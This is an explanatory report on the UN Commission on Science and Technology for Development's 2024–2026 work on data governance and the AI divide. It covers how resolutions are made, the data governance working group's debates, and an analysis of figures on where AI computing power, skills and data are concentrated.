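# The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development on data and AI divides, 2024–2026

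## What the Commission is and how a session produces a resolution

The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) is the United Nations body where governments discuss how science and technology can serve development. Its parent body is the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, or the Council). The Commission meets for one week a year, now in Geneva. According to UNCTAD's *Mandate and Institutional Background*, the UN set it up in 1992 while reorganising its economic and social work, and the Commission first met in New York in April 1993. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has provided the secretariat since that July.

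From 2024 to 2026, the Commission's sessions dealt with data, scientific cooperation and, increasingly, the gap between countries that can build and use artificial intelligence and those that cannot. The Commission gives advice but cannot regulate AI companies or pay for data centres. Its advice comes in reports, which UNCTAD drafts, and resolutions, which governments negotiate. No government has to agree to a report, but a resolution needs the support of most members, and governments usually seek the consent of all. Reports and resolutions on the same subject can therefore differ a good deal.

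### Members, observers and secretariat

The Council elects the Commission's 43 member states for four-year terms, so the membership changes. An undated overview by ESCAP, the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, lists the Russian Federation among nine members from that region, but in April 2026 the Russian delegate spoke as an observer. The session is run by a Chair and four Vice-Chairs, one from each of the UN's five regional groups, and the post of Chair rotates among the groups. Zhang Xian of China chaired in 2026, with Vice-Chairs from Brazil, Estonia, the Gambia and Switzerland.

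States outside the 43 may attend and speak but not vote. Zhang told the Council that participants came from 95 countries in 2026, so at least 52 were not members. Kenya, Saudi Arabia and South Africa spoke as observers in the AI debate that year, and Italy spoke for the European Union in the debate on digital development. Companies, international organisations and civil society groups can take part too. For the Commission's preparatory meeting in November 2025, a non-governmental organisation needed either consultative status with the Council or accreditation from the World Summit on the Information Society, according to UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 2025-2026 Inter-sessional Panel* (2025).

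UNCTAD's staff do most of the writing. They collect material from governments, draft the background papers, convene the preparatory meeting and present the main report to the session. They also run some technical projects in developing countries and report on them to the Commission each year.

### Two tasks

The older of the Commission's two tasks is to advise the Council and the UN General Assembly on science and technology for development. It organises this work around priority themes, which it chooses at one annual session for study and debate at the next. *Commission on Science and Technology for Development*, an entry on the digital policy website Digital Watch, lists blockchain as a theme for 2021 and water and sanitation for 2023. The Commission still had two themes a year in 2024, according to UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, twenty-seventh session*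 (2024). It debated only one in 2026 and has chosen only one for 2027.

| Session | Dates | Priority themes |
|---|---|---|
| 27th | 15–19 April 2024 | Data for development; Global cooperation in science, technology and innovation for development |
| 28th | 7–11 April 2025 | Diversifying economies in a world of accelerated digitalization; Technology foresight and technology assessment for sustainable development |
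| 29th | 20–24 April 2026 | Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence |
| 30th | 19–23 April 2027 | Data governance for development: from asymmetry to equitable stewardship |

The first theme of 2025 was how developing countries can move into new industries as production becomes more digital. The United Nations' *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025) gives telemedicine and electronic commerce as examples, and warns that automation and digital tools may lead firms to move production back to richer countries. The second theme was two planning methods. Technology assessment evaluates a technology's effects on society, the economy and the environment to guide near-term decisions, while technology foresight explores emerging technologies and their long-term effects. The UN report on the theme, quoted by IISD (2025), a sustainable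 development institute, describes building the capacity for either as "neither easy nor inexpensive".

The Commission's other task, which it has had since 2006, is to review progress each year on the plan for spreading digital technology that came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, and to advise the Council on what to do next. The UN held the summit in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The plan is divided into areas of work called action lines, which UN agencies look after. The General Assembly finished a twenty-year review of the summit in December 2025 and set the next one for 2035. The General Assembly had expanded this side of the Commission's work in September 2024, when it adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. It gave the Commission a part in reviewing the compact and asked it to form a working group on data governance.

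Much of the vocabulary of the AI debate comes from the summit follow-up. In the Commission's work, "digital divide" first meant unequal access to the internet. Digital Watch describes the term as also covering affordability, connection quality, digital skills and the gap between men and women. Governments have since broadened it further. In the draft resolution on the summit that they negotiated in April 2026, they expressed concern about divides in the "access, usage and development of digital technologies, such as artificial intelligence".

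The AI divide is the gap between countries in the ability to build, adapt and use AI. A country can close much of its digital divide and still lag in AI. Cheap mobile data lets people use a chatbot run by a foreign company, but training a model domestically also takes data, skilled staff and compute. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run AI models. Governments mention both divides in one paragraph of the April 2026 draft but do not define either there.

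### From theme to resolution

A full cycle takes about fifteen months. It starts at an annual session, where member states choose the next theme. They chose AI in April 2025. The Council then approves the theme as part of the agenda for the following session. eTrade for all's early notice, *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 2025-2026 Inter-sessional Panel* (2025), announced a second theme, on national innovation systems, but UNCTAD's notice for the same meeting lists only AI.

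Next, UNCTAD asks governments and UN agencies for contributions. Seventeen governments and nine UN bodies sent material on AI. The governments included Brazil, China, Japan and Uzbekistan, but not the United States. UNCTAD publishes the contributors' papers with a disclaimer that the views are their own, as it did with UNESCO (2025). The effort put into them varies. For the 2027 theme, Iran (2026) answered UNCTAD's questionnaire in twelve pages, while WHO (2026) sent a single page.

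UNCTAD's staff then write an issues paper, which draws on the contributions, published research and UNCTAD's own work, including its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. This cycle's paper, *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* (2025), is marked as an unedited draft and ends with recommendations and discussion questions. Many of the governments' contributions appear in its footnotes as examples, such as a Peruvian ministry's use of satellite images to detect crop pests. Since the ministries are describing their own projects, the examples are better evidence of what governments are trying than of how well it works.

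The issues paper goes to the intersessional panel, the preparatory meeting between two annual sessions. The panel on AI met in Geneva for one day, on 17 November 2025. Participants discuss the paper but do not negotiate it line by line. Their comments affect the later text if UNCTAD's staff take them up.

The staff draft the Secretary-General's report, the official paper on the theme, from the issues paper, the panel's findings and the contributions. The UN publishes it in the Secretary-General's name. One such report, the United Nations' *Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), came out on 9 February, ten weeks before that year's session. Member states can criticise the report in the debate but cannot amend it.

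The redrafting can change the content. In the issues paper, UNCTAD's staff cited a 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which reported that AI nearly doubled the output of top researchers and did little for the bottom third. The university had announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the study's data. The matching paragraph of the Secretary-General's report omits the figures and the citation, and keeps only a general remark that scientific expertise and familiarity with AI influence how researchers adopt the technology and what they gain from it.

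The session ran from 20 to 24 April 2026. The AI debate took place on the first day. UNCTAD's staff introduced the report, invited experts spoke, and then delegates took the floor. UNCTAD's plan for the debate (2026) allowed fifteen minutes for each expert and five for each delegate. Member states agree on a text in informal consultations during the session, not in the debate. These consultations are the first stage of the cycle in which governments control the wording.

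Governments negotiate two draft resolutions, one on the World Summit and one on science, technology and innovation in general. In 2026 the Vice-Chairs from Brazil and Switzerland led the talks on the first, and those from the Gambia and Estonia led the second. A priority theme goes into the general text on science and technology rather than a resolution of its own. Negotiators carry over much of that text from year to year, and in the 2026 version governments recommended that future talks on improving the resolution proceed by "retaining the equilibrium reached in previous years". They were more willing to cut the World Summit text, which went from at least 135 numbered paragraphs in 2025 to 77 in 2026.

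A government that objects to a draft resolution can let it pass and put its objection on record. On 24 April 2026, before the Commission adopted the World Summit draft, Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador dissociated themselves from a paragraph on the gap between women's and men's access to digital technology. Brazil reserved its position on the terms for technology transfer in the other draft. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026) lists these objections, but the disputed paragraphs stayed in the drafts. A member can also vote against the whole draft. CADE's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation* (2025) reports that the United States did so in April 2025, when the Commission adopted that year's World Summit text by 33 votes to one.

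The Council can adopt, amend or reject the Commission's drafts, but in practice a government that wants different wording has to get it at the Commission's April session. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the Council's meeting on 21 July 2026, Zhang introduced the session's results in a recorded video, no delegation asked to speak, and the Council adopted both drafts without objection. The resolution on science and technology reproduces the Commission's draft. The Council had also adopted the World Summit text without a vote in July 2024 and by consensus in July 2025, three months after the United States voted against it.

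### What a Council resolution can do

Under the UN Charter, the Council may make recommendations to states on economic and social matters but cannot bind them. ECOSOC's *Science, technology and innovation for development* (2026) uses even softer wording. In it, the Council "recommends the following for consideration" by governments and encourages them "to consider taking" a list of actions. It also encourages the Commission to invite countries to report on their progress, but sets no deadline.

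The resolution also provides no money. The General Assembly controls the UN's budget, and the Council can only encourage others to spend. UNCTAD reviews developing countries' science and innovation policies on request. The Council would like it to do more of these reviews, and so encourages it "to seek funding proactively", which means finding donors. When governments give UN agencies new work on the World Summit, they sometimes require them to do it within their existing mandates and resources.

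Resolutions carry more weight inside the UN system, where the Council can decide how the Commission works and request reports from UN bodies. In the World Summit resolution of July 2026, for example, the Council decided that the Commission would revisit that resolution every two years from 2028, while still reviewing progress annually. The General Assembly can also turn the Council's advice into an instruction. In July 2025 the Council recommended that a coordinating group of UN agencies draw up a joint plan for carrying out the World Summit's goals and the Global Digital Compact together. The General Assembly took up the idea in its December review, and the agencies brought a first version to the Commission in April 2026. Governments there asked for a more detailed plan with timelines, clear responsibilities and measurable targets.

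## Data for development: the 2024 findings and the working group that followed

The working group on data governance began as the last suggestion in a Commission report, the United Nations' *Data for development* (2024), and the General Assembly later requested it in the Global Digital Compact. Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, hold, share and profit from data. UNCTAD's staff wrote the report for the Commission's April 2024 session, using material from 23 governments. *Data for development* argues that data could greatly help poorer countries but that richer ones now get most of the benefit, and that a global framework for data governance would help to change this.

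### What data are and what a country needs to use them

UNCTAD's staff define data as digital observations that people can store, send or process, and from which they can draw knowledge. Examples include a temperature reading and a shop's record of what a customer bought. Unlike raw materials, data exist only because somebody decides what to record, about whom and with what equipment. Those decisions reflect goals and biases, so the staff call data "neither objective nor neutral".

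ODET (2026), the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies, gives an example from Malawi. Conventional systems for reporting emergencies are designed for callers who can read, own a smartphone and speak a dominant language. A large share of the rural population meets none of these conditions, so its emergencies are missing from the records that officials use to allocate resources. An official who treated those records as a neutral measure of need would send help to the wrong places.

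The 2024 report lists seven things a country needs before data are useful to it. The data must be of good quality, meaning accurate, complete, timely, relevant and consistent. Computer systems must be interoperable, or able to exchange data and use what they receive. The country also needs infrastructure for collecting and storing data, people with the skills to analyse them, privacy rules that citizens trust, protection against cyberattacks, and money for all of this. A gap in one area can waste the effort put into the others. Data scientists at a consultation in Pretoria told ODET that the South African government publishes documents almost exclusively as PDFs, and that officials routinely refuse requests for formats a computer can process.

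UNCTAD's staff warn that without these foundations, poorer countries may become "mere data consumers". The phrase is slightly misleading, because people in these countries also supply data when they use foreign search engines, online shops and social networks. The companies that run these services collect and analyse the data, use them for advertising and new products, and earn most of the income. The countries themselves lack the equipment and skills to do the same. The poorest also struggle to pay for writing and enforcing data protection laws, and have little say in international talks on the rules.

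This account is plausible, but UNCTAD's staff offer very few measurements to support it. They write that "millions of people remain offline", but 2.2 billion were still offline in 2025, according to figures from the UN's telecommunication agency that ODET cites. They state that a few Chinese and American platforms dominate the world's data traffic, but don't say what share those platforms carry. They also don't estimate how much income poorer countries lose, or say which of the seven needs a government should meet first if it can't afford to meet them all at once.

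### Which rules the report recommends

The staff describe three approaches to data governance. In the United States, private companies control most data and treat it as a business asset. China puts the state in charge of data, and the European Union gives individuals rights over data about themselves. A small country that trades with all three may have to satisfy three sets of rules it had no part in writing, and its choice among them can affect its trade.

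This typology is a rather coarse description of the three powers. China, for instance, also has a law protecting personal information. The typology is also a poor guide to diplomacy, since the United States argued most firmly from state sovereignty when the working group met in 2025.

UNCTAD's staff recommend a mixture of hard law, which courts and regulators can enforce, and soft law, such as codes of conduct, outside accreditation and whistleblower schemes. They would keep strict advance regulation mainly for cases where the risks are too high for trial and error. Elsewhere, they argue, it can slow innovation, drive investment to less cautious countries and favour large firms, which have the staff and money to comply when a start-up may not. But they admit that soft law can lead to "ethics washing", in which companies advertise ethical standards that have little substance. Voluntary principles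 therefore need some means of holding companies to them.

This caution is hard to reconcile with other parts of the report, and governments could find support in it either for regulating companies or for leaving them alone. The staff also call for antitrust policy and scrutiny of mergers in data-driven industries, and they ask governments to "address the concentration of infrastructural power in data markets". Merger control is a form of advance regulation. Governments could resolve much of the conflict by putting heavy duties on only the largest firms, but the staff do not propose this. They also cite no study for the claim that early regulation helps incumbents.

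The staff then propose seven principles:

- **Human rights:** data governance should be consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
- **Context:** people who base decisions on data should take account of how others produced them.
- **Risk and innovation:** rules should address risks without unduly hindering new uses.
- **Empowerment:** people need skills, tools and access to infrastructure, and indigenous knowledge needs protection.
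- **Several layers:** governments should combine hard and soft law.
- **Many stakeholders:** companies, researchers, civil society and technical experts should take part alongside governments.
- **Youth:** young people should have a say, since they will live with the results.

The first principle, human rights, was contentious from the start. At the preparatory meeting in Lisbon in November 2023, Egypt's delegate said that human rights and democracy were outside the Commission's mandate and doubted that common governance frameworks would suit every country, according to UNCTAD's *Report on the intersessional panel meeting* (2024). UNCTAD's staff still put human rights first. Their seven principles left out market power and the question of who should share in the income from data, both of which became central demands in the working group.

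Most of the report's eleven suggestions are less contentious. The seven for governments include training citizens and officials in data literacy, consulting the public and having outsiders audit how organisations handle data. Of the four for the international community, three concern free access to publicly funded research, the transfer of technology and skills, and support for national statistical systems. The fourth, in paragraph 94(d), is to consider setting up a working group within the Commission to discuss the principles of a global framework for data governance.

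### From a suggestion to a working group

Governments responded cautiously to paragraph 94(d). In April 2024 they agreed only that the Commission "should be encouraged to consider establishing" such a group, according to CSTD's *Report on the twenty-seventh session* (2024). Five months later, the General Assembly directly asked the Commission to establish a working group for a dialogue on data governance "at all levels as relevant for development". ITU's *Interoperable data governance* reproduces this request from paragraph 48 of the Global Digital Compact.

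The rest of the paragraph uses softer language, in which the General Assembly "encouraged" the group to report on its progress by the Assembly's eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026. The report is to include follow-up recommendations, which "may include" principles of data governance, ways to make data systems interoperable, thoughts on sharing the benefits of data, and options for safe and trusted data flows. Paragraph 49 commits governments to build on the group's work in seeking "common understandings", but not to negotiate a treaty.

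The Commission's Bureau, made up of its Chair and Vice-Chairs, settled the membership on 17 March 2025. The group has 27 member states and 27 members from outside government. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* lists seven states from Africa, six from Asia and the Pacific, three from Eastern Europe, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and six from Western Europe and other states. China, India, Brazil, Germany and the United States are members. Of the non-government members, eight come from business, eight from civil society, seven from universities and four from the technical community. They take part "on equal footing" with states, which they cannot do in the Commission itself.

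The group spent its first two meetings deciding its purpose. In a March 2025 draft of the terms of reference, CSTD (2025) had tasked the group with producing "detailed proposals for interoperability and equitable benefit-sharing mechanisms". Members set the draft aside and started again. At the first meeting, in May, the United States objected to any reaffirmation of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, while Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil, Ecuador and Austria wanted to keep the compact's language on the goals and on equity. The final version, CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025), refers to paragraph 48 without repeating its contents, which avoids the dispute. It provides for a report on progress but omits the detailed proposals.

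Members also argued over how to record disagreement. Austria, Switzerland and many others wanted the report to include divergent views where members could not agree. The United States replied that even a summary of dissent should need everyone's consent, which would have let any single member block it. Under the compromise of July 2025, the group works by consensus, but where that fails the Chair adds a "Chair's note" on the disagreement. Members may comment on the note, but the terms give them no veto over it. The Chair must not present either side as a majority or a minority.

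### Four tracks and the arguments within them

The group divided its work into four tracks, one for each topic in paragraph 48. A government member and a non-government member lead each track. The work began with a survey of members and observers in August 2025, and UNCTAD's staff summarised the answers.

| Track | Led by | Contributions to the first summary |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of data governance | Tanzania; Alejandro Saucedo of Zalando (business) | 28 |
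| Interoperability of data systems | Indonesia; Renata Ávila of the Open Knowledge Foundation (civil society) | 31 |
| Sharing the benefits of data | Brazil; Nick Ashton-Hart of APCO (business) | 23 |
| Safe, secure and trusted data flows | Ecuador; Wendy Hall (academia) | 25 |

The working group's participants disagree over whether the UN should have any common principles for data governance. According to CSTD's *Chair's Summary* (2025) of the first meeting, the United States holds that data governance is a national matter, that countries already do it differently, and that the group should help them exchange information and build skills. Anthony Wong, another participant, called equity and interoperability essential principles, and said that paragraph 48 was a charter from the General Assembly that the group must not amend. But paragraph 48 only lists common principles among the things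 that the recommendations "may include", so the group could recommend none and still be within its mandate.

Other states appeal to sovereignty for different reasons. The Gambia asked for a section of the report on "data sovereignty and self-determination", together with remedies for unequal power. It wants the UN to help countries gain more control over data that foreign companies now hold, whereas the United States used sovereignty as a reason for the UN to do less. ODET adds that a country cannot exercise sovereignty over its data in practice if it has nowhere to store and process them.

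Even members who want common principles have to choose between them. *Data Governance Principles as Relevant to Development*, by the Indian civil society organisation IT for Change, lists twelve that recur in existing frameworks, including consent, open access, data security and innovation, and points out that they conflict. For example, opening a health database helps researchers but can expose patients. IT for Change would settle such conflicts by putting development first. That gives the group a direction, but a ministry of health and a patients' association on opposite sides of a dispute could both claim to be serving development.

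At the Lisbon meeting, Switzerland's delegate supported the free flow of data, along with national and international work to make data governance trustworthy. The case for free flow is partly commercial, and modern trade agreements often limit data localisation, the practice of requiring companies to keep data inside a country. The case is also practical, because health ministries need one another's infection figures quickly in a pandemic, an example that UNCTAD's staff used in 2024. Business members have tended to ask for working standards. Saucedo, for example, wanted the group to start with a shared classification of data, records of where data came from, and compatible controls on who may use the data.

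Anita Gurumurthy, who heads IT for Change and belongs to the working group, thinks that free data flows with privacy protection would not address the main problem. Privacy law gives each person some control over their own record, but much of the commercial value comes from combining millions of records. In *Critical Concerns on Data Governance and Development*, she objects to "the enclosure of the societal data commons by first movers", meaning that the companies that arrived early have taken control of data that whole societies produced. She wants communities to have collective rights in data, including a right to share in the benefits. She made the case for governing data as a resource in an earlier submission, *Considerations of Sharing the Benefits of Data* (2025).

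In *SC Input to UN CSTD WG on Data Governance Track 3* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks the UN working group to consider mandatory benefit-sharing when companies move data across borders and make money from it. It puts the revenue of data brokers, firms that buy and sell data, at about $434 billion in 2025. A charge on transfers would make moving data more expensive, though, and governments would probably have to exempt the disease and climate data they most want shared.

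A more basic objection is that it is hard to work out who is owed what, which ODET calls the traceability problem. Much of the value of data appears only after someone has combined them with other data or trained an AI system on them, and by then it is hard to tell how much any one dataset contributed. The best reply is to settle the price at the start. ODET describes a South African collection of speech recordings that is free for African researchers, while everyone else pays a fee that funds the creation of more local data. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data likewise recommends agreeing on terms before or when data enter an AI system, since removing data from a trained model can be difficult or impossible. But this works only for data that somebody still controls, and a platform that already holds ten years of its users' records has no need to buy a licence.

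Arguments about benefit-sharing are not always between rich and poor countries. At ODET's consultations, participants complained that AI4Bharat, an Indian research centre that builds language technology, had gained a great deal from public language data and given nothing comparable back. They proposed data fiduciaries, neutral intermediaries between data providers and users, to ensure that providers get a fair return. ODET also wants communities that hold knowledge in common to be able to give or refuse consent collectively.

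Contributors saw clear gains for trade and public services from interoperability, which looks like the most technical of the four tracks. They also warned that it could lower data protection to the level of the weakest partner and strengthen companies that are already dominant. For example, a common format that lets two hospitals exchange records also makes it easier for a large firm to gather records from both. The Global Partnership proposes agreeing on technical standards internationally and letting each country decide who gets access.

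IT for Change's *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* argues that the group should not handle the four tracks in isolation. The hospital example suggests why, since a decision about formats affects who profits. The group put links between the tracks on the agenda of its fifth meeting, according to Digital Watch's *Fifth meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*.

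### The progress report and the 2027 theme

The working group's progress report had not reached the General Assembly when the eighty-first session opened. The July 2025 work plan scheduled the group's sixth meeting for April 2026, before the Commission's annual session. The first Chair, Péter Major of Hungary, died in 2025, and Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota of Brazil became interim Chair. In March 2026 members were still discussing an outline. They took up a first full draft at the sixth meeting, on 18 and 19 June, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). The eighth meeting was still meant to prepare the report, and UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026) announced it for 4 and 5 November.

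The group can still meet its deadline because the eighty-first session lasts until September 2027. Zhang (2026), in *Briefing by Mr. Xian Zhang*, told the Council in July that the Commission would consider the report in April 2027 before it went to the General Assembly. Governments therefore had no agreed recommendations from the group to act on in 2026, two years after asking for them.

The June draft touches on AI, and the Global Partnership quotes its statement that AI systems "depend on data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability", where provenance means a record of where data came from. The Global Partnership wants the group to go further and set separate rules for the data that developers use to train a model and the data that users type into it, because a company can delete a user's question far more easily than it can remove a fact from a trained model. It also wants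 benefit-sharing to cover the workers who label training data, often on short contracts and for low pay.

The Commission will take up the same questions in its priority theme for 2027, "Data governance for development: from asymmetry to equitable stewardship". The Gambia and Gurumurthy had asked for references to stewardship and unequal power, and the title is closer to their language than to that of the United States. The description UNCTAD sent to contributors, which WHO reproduces, is more balanced. It covers infrastructure and ownership, and lists both "free and trusted cross-border flows" and benefit-sharing, with neither given priority.

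The theme also gives countries outside the working group a way to take part. UNCTAD's *Non-Official Documents* lists contributions from two non-members, Latvia and Portugal, and three members, India, Indonesia and Peru. UNCTAD planned to present its issues paper to the preparatory meeting on 6 November 2026, the day after the working group's eighth meeting. Governments should therefore have both the group's report and a new report by the Secretary-General at the April 2027 session.

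ODET's contribution consists largely of practical cases, which member states had requested after the working group's first meetings. ODET takes this request as a sign that the discussion of principles had gone further than the evidence supported. In Malawi, one project has recorded thousands of voices so that people can report emergencies by speaking into a basic mobile phone, free of charge. Software trained on the recordings transcribes each call for the district's emergency responders, and the project typically deletes the report after use. Like the other projects ODET examined, it has yet to secure its future beyond its first grants.

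## How concentrated AI computing power, skills and data are

Computing power for AI is heavily concentrated in the United States, with China a distant second. The gap in skills is narrower, and there are almost no good figures on who holds the data. Little of this evidence comes from the Commission's official paper on AI, the Secretary-General's 2026 report, which deals mainly with how AI changes research and how innovation policy should respond. Most of the measurements are in UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, published on 7 April 2025, the day the Commission's 2025 session opened.

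UNCTAD took many of its figures from other organisations, such as Stanford University, and grouped what a country needs for AI under infrastructure, data and skills. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, contains newer figures. In 2025 the General Assembly created this panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first full report in 2027.

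### Infrastructure

UNCTAD's staff measured computing power using the June 2024 edition of TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The United States had about a third of the 500 machines and more than half of their combined performance. China had 80 machines, but their combined performance was less than a tenth of that of the American machines. Among developing countries, few besides Brazil, China, India and Russia had powerful supercomputers or large data centres.

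Countries can also rent computing power over the internet from cloud companies. The staff counted the services that eight large providers, five American and three Chinese, offered in each country in mid-2024. China had 190, the United States 145 and the whole of Africa 13. The staff write that China and the United States had more than the rest of the world combined, but the staff's regional figures total 770, of which the two countries had 335, or 44%. At the end of 2023, eight companies, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had about 80% of the cloud market.

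Cost helps to explain why so few organisations build the most advanced models. The cost of training one has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a developer who spent $10 million on a model would need about $138 million for its successor three years later. According to Stanford's figures, investors put $67 billion into American AI companies in 2023, which was 70% of all private AI investment. Chinese companies received $7.8 billion and Indian companies $1.4 billion.

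UNCTAD's staff also cite a European Commission finding that 100 companies carried out over 40% of the world's business research in 2022. About half of these companies were based in the United States and 13% in China, whose share was 2% ten years earlier. None were based in any other developing country. These figures are weak evidence about AI because they cover all kinds of research, including research on medicines and cars. Software and computer services made up only about a quarter of the 100 companies' research spending.

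### Data

UNCTAD's staff had no direct measure of how much data a country has or who controls them, so they used two substitutes from ITU figures for 2023 or the latest available year. They used the price of fixed broadband as a share of income per head to indicate a country's capacity to adopt AI, and the volume of fixed broadband traffic to indicate its capacity to develop AI. China had the most traffic in the world, and its broadband price fell in a decade from about 5% of income per head to 0.5%, a sixth of the global median. Many developing countries were still far from ITU's target of 2%.

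Traffic is a poor measure of useful data. Streaming a film adds to traffic but gives local developers nothing to train a model on, and foreign platforms keep the records of their local users. The staff also list the United States among the countries with abundant data, although they had no comparable traffic figures for it.

Language coverage is a better measure, because a model learns a language from text and speech in that language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the United Nations panel finds that developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. The panel reproduces a map of countries' scores, which are based on the datasets and models available in each country's native languages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share both. The scores run from 0.02 to 0.89. The panel also cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the social and digital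 foundations needed to include them in AI systems. For those languages, the main obstacle may be a lack of investment.

### Skills

The main skills indicator is the number of accounts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. By UNCTAD's calculations, the United States had 19.7 million accounts in 2023, India 12.8 million, China 9.1 million and Brazil 4.2 million. In one year the number grew by 45% in Nigeria and by 41% in Ghana and Kenya. This is the most encouraging of the indicators for developing countries, but an account holder is not necessarily an AI engineer, or even a working programmer. Singapore's accounts equalled 27% of its working-age population, which seems too high for a count of software developers.

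The staff used a second skills indicator, the share of working-age people with an advanced degree, to represent the capacity to adopt AI. The least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest, scored low on both skills indicators.

Advanced research is more concentrated. From 2000 to 2023, China and the United States produced about a third of the world's AI publications and 60% of its AI patents. About half of the top AI researchers came from China, 18% from the United States and 12% from Europe, according to 2024 figures from MacroPolo, a think tank. MacroPolo counted researchers by country of origin, so a Chinese researcher at a Californian company would count towards China's total while adding to American capacity.

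Patents show who has claimed an invention but not who uses it. UNCTAD measures a country's specialisation in AI by dividing its share of AI patents by its share of patents in all the advanced technologies UNCTAD tracks. India scores 1.7 and China 0.8. This means that AI makes up a larger part of India's patents in these technologies than of China's, not that India has more AI patents.

### The readiness index and the 118 absent countries

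UNCTAD's staff also rank 170 economies by their readiness for "frontier technologies". These are 17 new technologies that include AI but also solar power, drones and gene editing. The staff combine five groups of indicators into a score from 0 to 1:

- **Digital networks:** for example, average download speed.
- **Skills:** years of schooling and the share of workers in highly skilled jobs.
- **Research:** publications and patents on the 17 technologies.
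- **Industry:** among other things, exports of high-technology manufactures.
- **Finance:** credit to the private sector as a share of GDP.

The United States came first in the index in 2024, followed by Sweden and the United Kingdom. Luxembourg came 17th and China 21st. China ranked first for research but 64th for skills and 101st for digital networks. The index thus gives high ranks to countries that are well prepared in every area, so it is a poor measure of which countries build AI. It is more informative about the poorest countries. The least developed countries' average skills score was less than half that of developing countries and less than a third that of developed ones.

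Another widely quoted figure is that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are absent from AI governance. UNCTAD's staff looked at seven international initiatives between 2019 and 2024, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none. Several of the seven came from bodies with restricted membership, such as the G7 and the G20, so most countries could not have chosen to join them. The staff did not count the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, which would have brought in nearly every country.

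Others have repeated the figure less precisely. The United Nations panel, citing UNCTAD, writes that the 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions", but all UN members can take part in the UN's own discussions, including those at the Commission. The original count is good evidence that rich countries wrote the early rules among themselves, but it doesn't measure a country's ability to build or use AI.

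National AI strategies are one sign of what governments are doing. By the end of 2023, about two thirds of developed countries had one. Only 6 of the world's 89 strategies came from the least developed countries, according to UNCTAD.

### The market forecast

At the opening of the 2026 session, governments heard that the AI market would grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. The speaker was quoting the 2025 report, according to the text of the statement, UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session*. The yearly growth rate follows from the two amounts:

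(4,800 ÷ 189)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.38

The market would have to grow by about 38% a year for ten years, ending up 25 times as large. UNCTAD's staff took the amounts from commercial market research and warn that the markets for different technologies overlap, so some sales may be counted twice.

The opening statement described the $4.8 trillion AI market as larger than Japan's economy, and an UNCTAD press release compared it to Germany's. Both comparisons make the market look bigger than it is, because market size is total sales, whereas GDP leaves out what companies buy from one another to make their products.

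The forecast gives only a world total, so even if it is accurate, it would not measure a divide between countries. If American companies made 70% of sales in both years, sales by everyone else would also grow by 38% a year, and their share would stay at 30%. The forecast would still be $4.8 trillion if the American share fell to 40% or rose to 90%. To measure the divide, governments would need to know who sells the AI, who buys it and who gains from using it.

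### What newer counts change

The TOP500 ranking misses most of the data centres that companies use for AI. Owners enter their machines voluntarily, and AI companies rarely do. The ranking also tests a kind of high-precision arithmetic that suits scientific simulation better than AI. The United Nations panel instead cites Konstantin Pilz and colleagues' count of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, both private and public. In 2025 the United States had 75% of these clusters' computing power, China 15% and all other countries 10%.

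The American share is therefore larger than TOP500 suggested, but China is less far behind. China had a fifth of the American computing power in this count and less than a tenth in TOP500. The new count is also incomplete, because it covers only clusters that researchers know about and leaves out small ones, which may be more common in other countries. In one caption the panel describes the American share as close to 75% of global AI computing capacity, but an incomplete count can't establish a global share.

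China's position depends heavily on what one measures:

| Measure | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in TOP500, June 2024 | about 33% | 16% | about 50% |
| Cloud services of eight providers, mid-2024 | 19% | 25% | 56% |
| Private AI investment, 2023 | 70% | 8% | 22% |
| Computing power of the largest AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 55% | 33% | 12% |

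The last row comes from Stanford's 2026 count, in which American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. China has 15% of the computing power, but its developers produced a third of the models, so computing power alone does not determine who can build AI. Companies produced 91% of the models, and universities and governments produced very few.

Recent spending suggests that the American lead in computing power will last. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle spent about $150 billion on equipment and buildings in 2023, and the United Nations panel cites a projection of $770 billion for 2026. UNCTAD's 2025 report cited a forecast of $200 billion for all AI-related investment in 2025. That forecast is not fully comparable with the $770 billion projection, because the five companies also build for other purposes, but it is clearly out of date.

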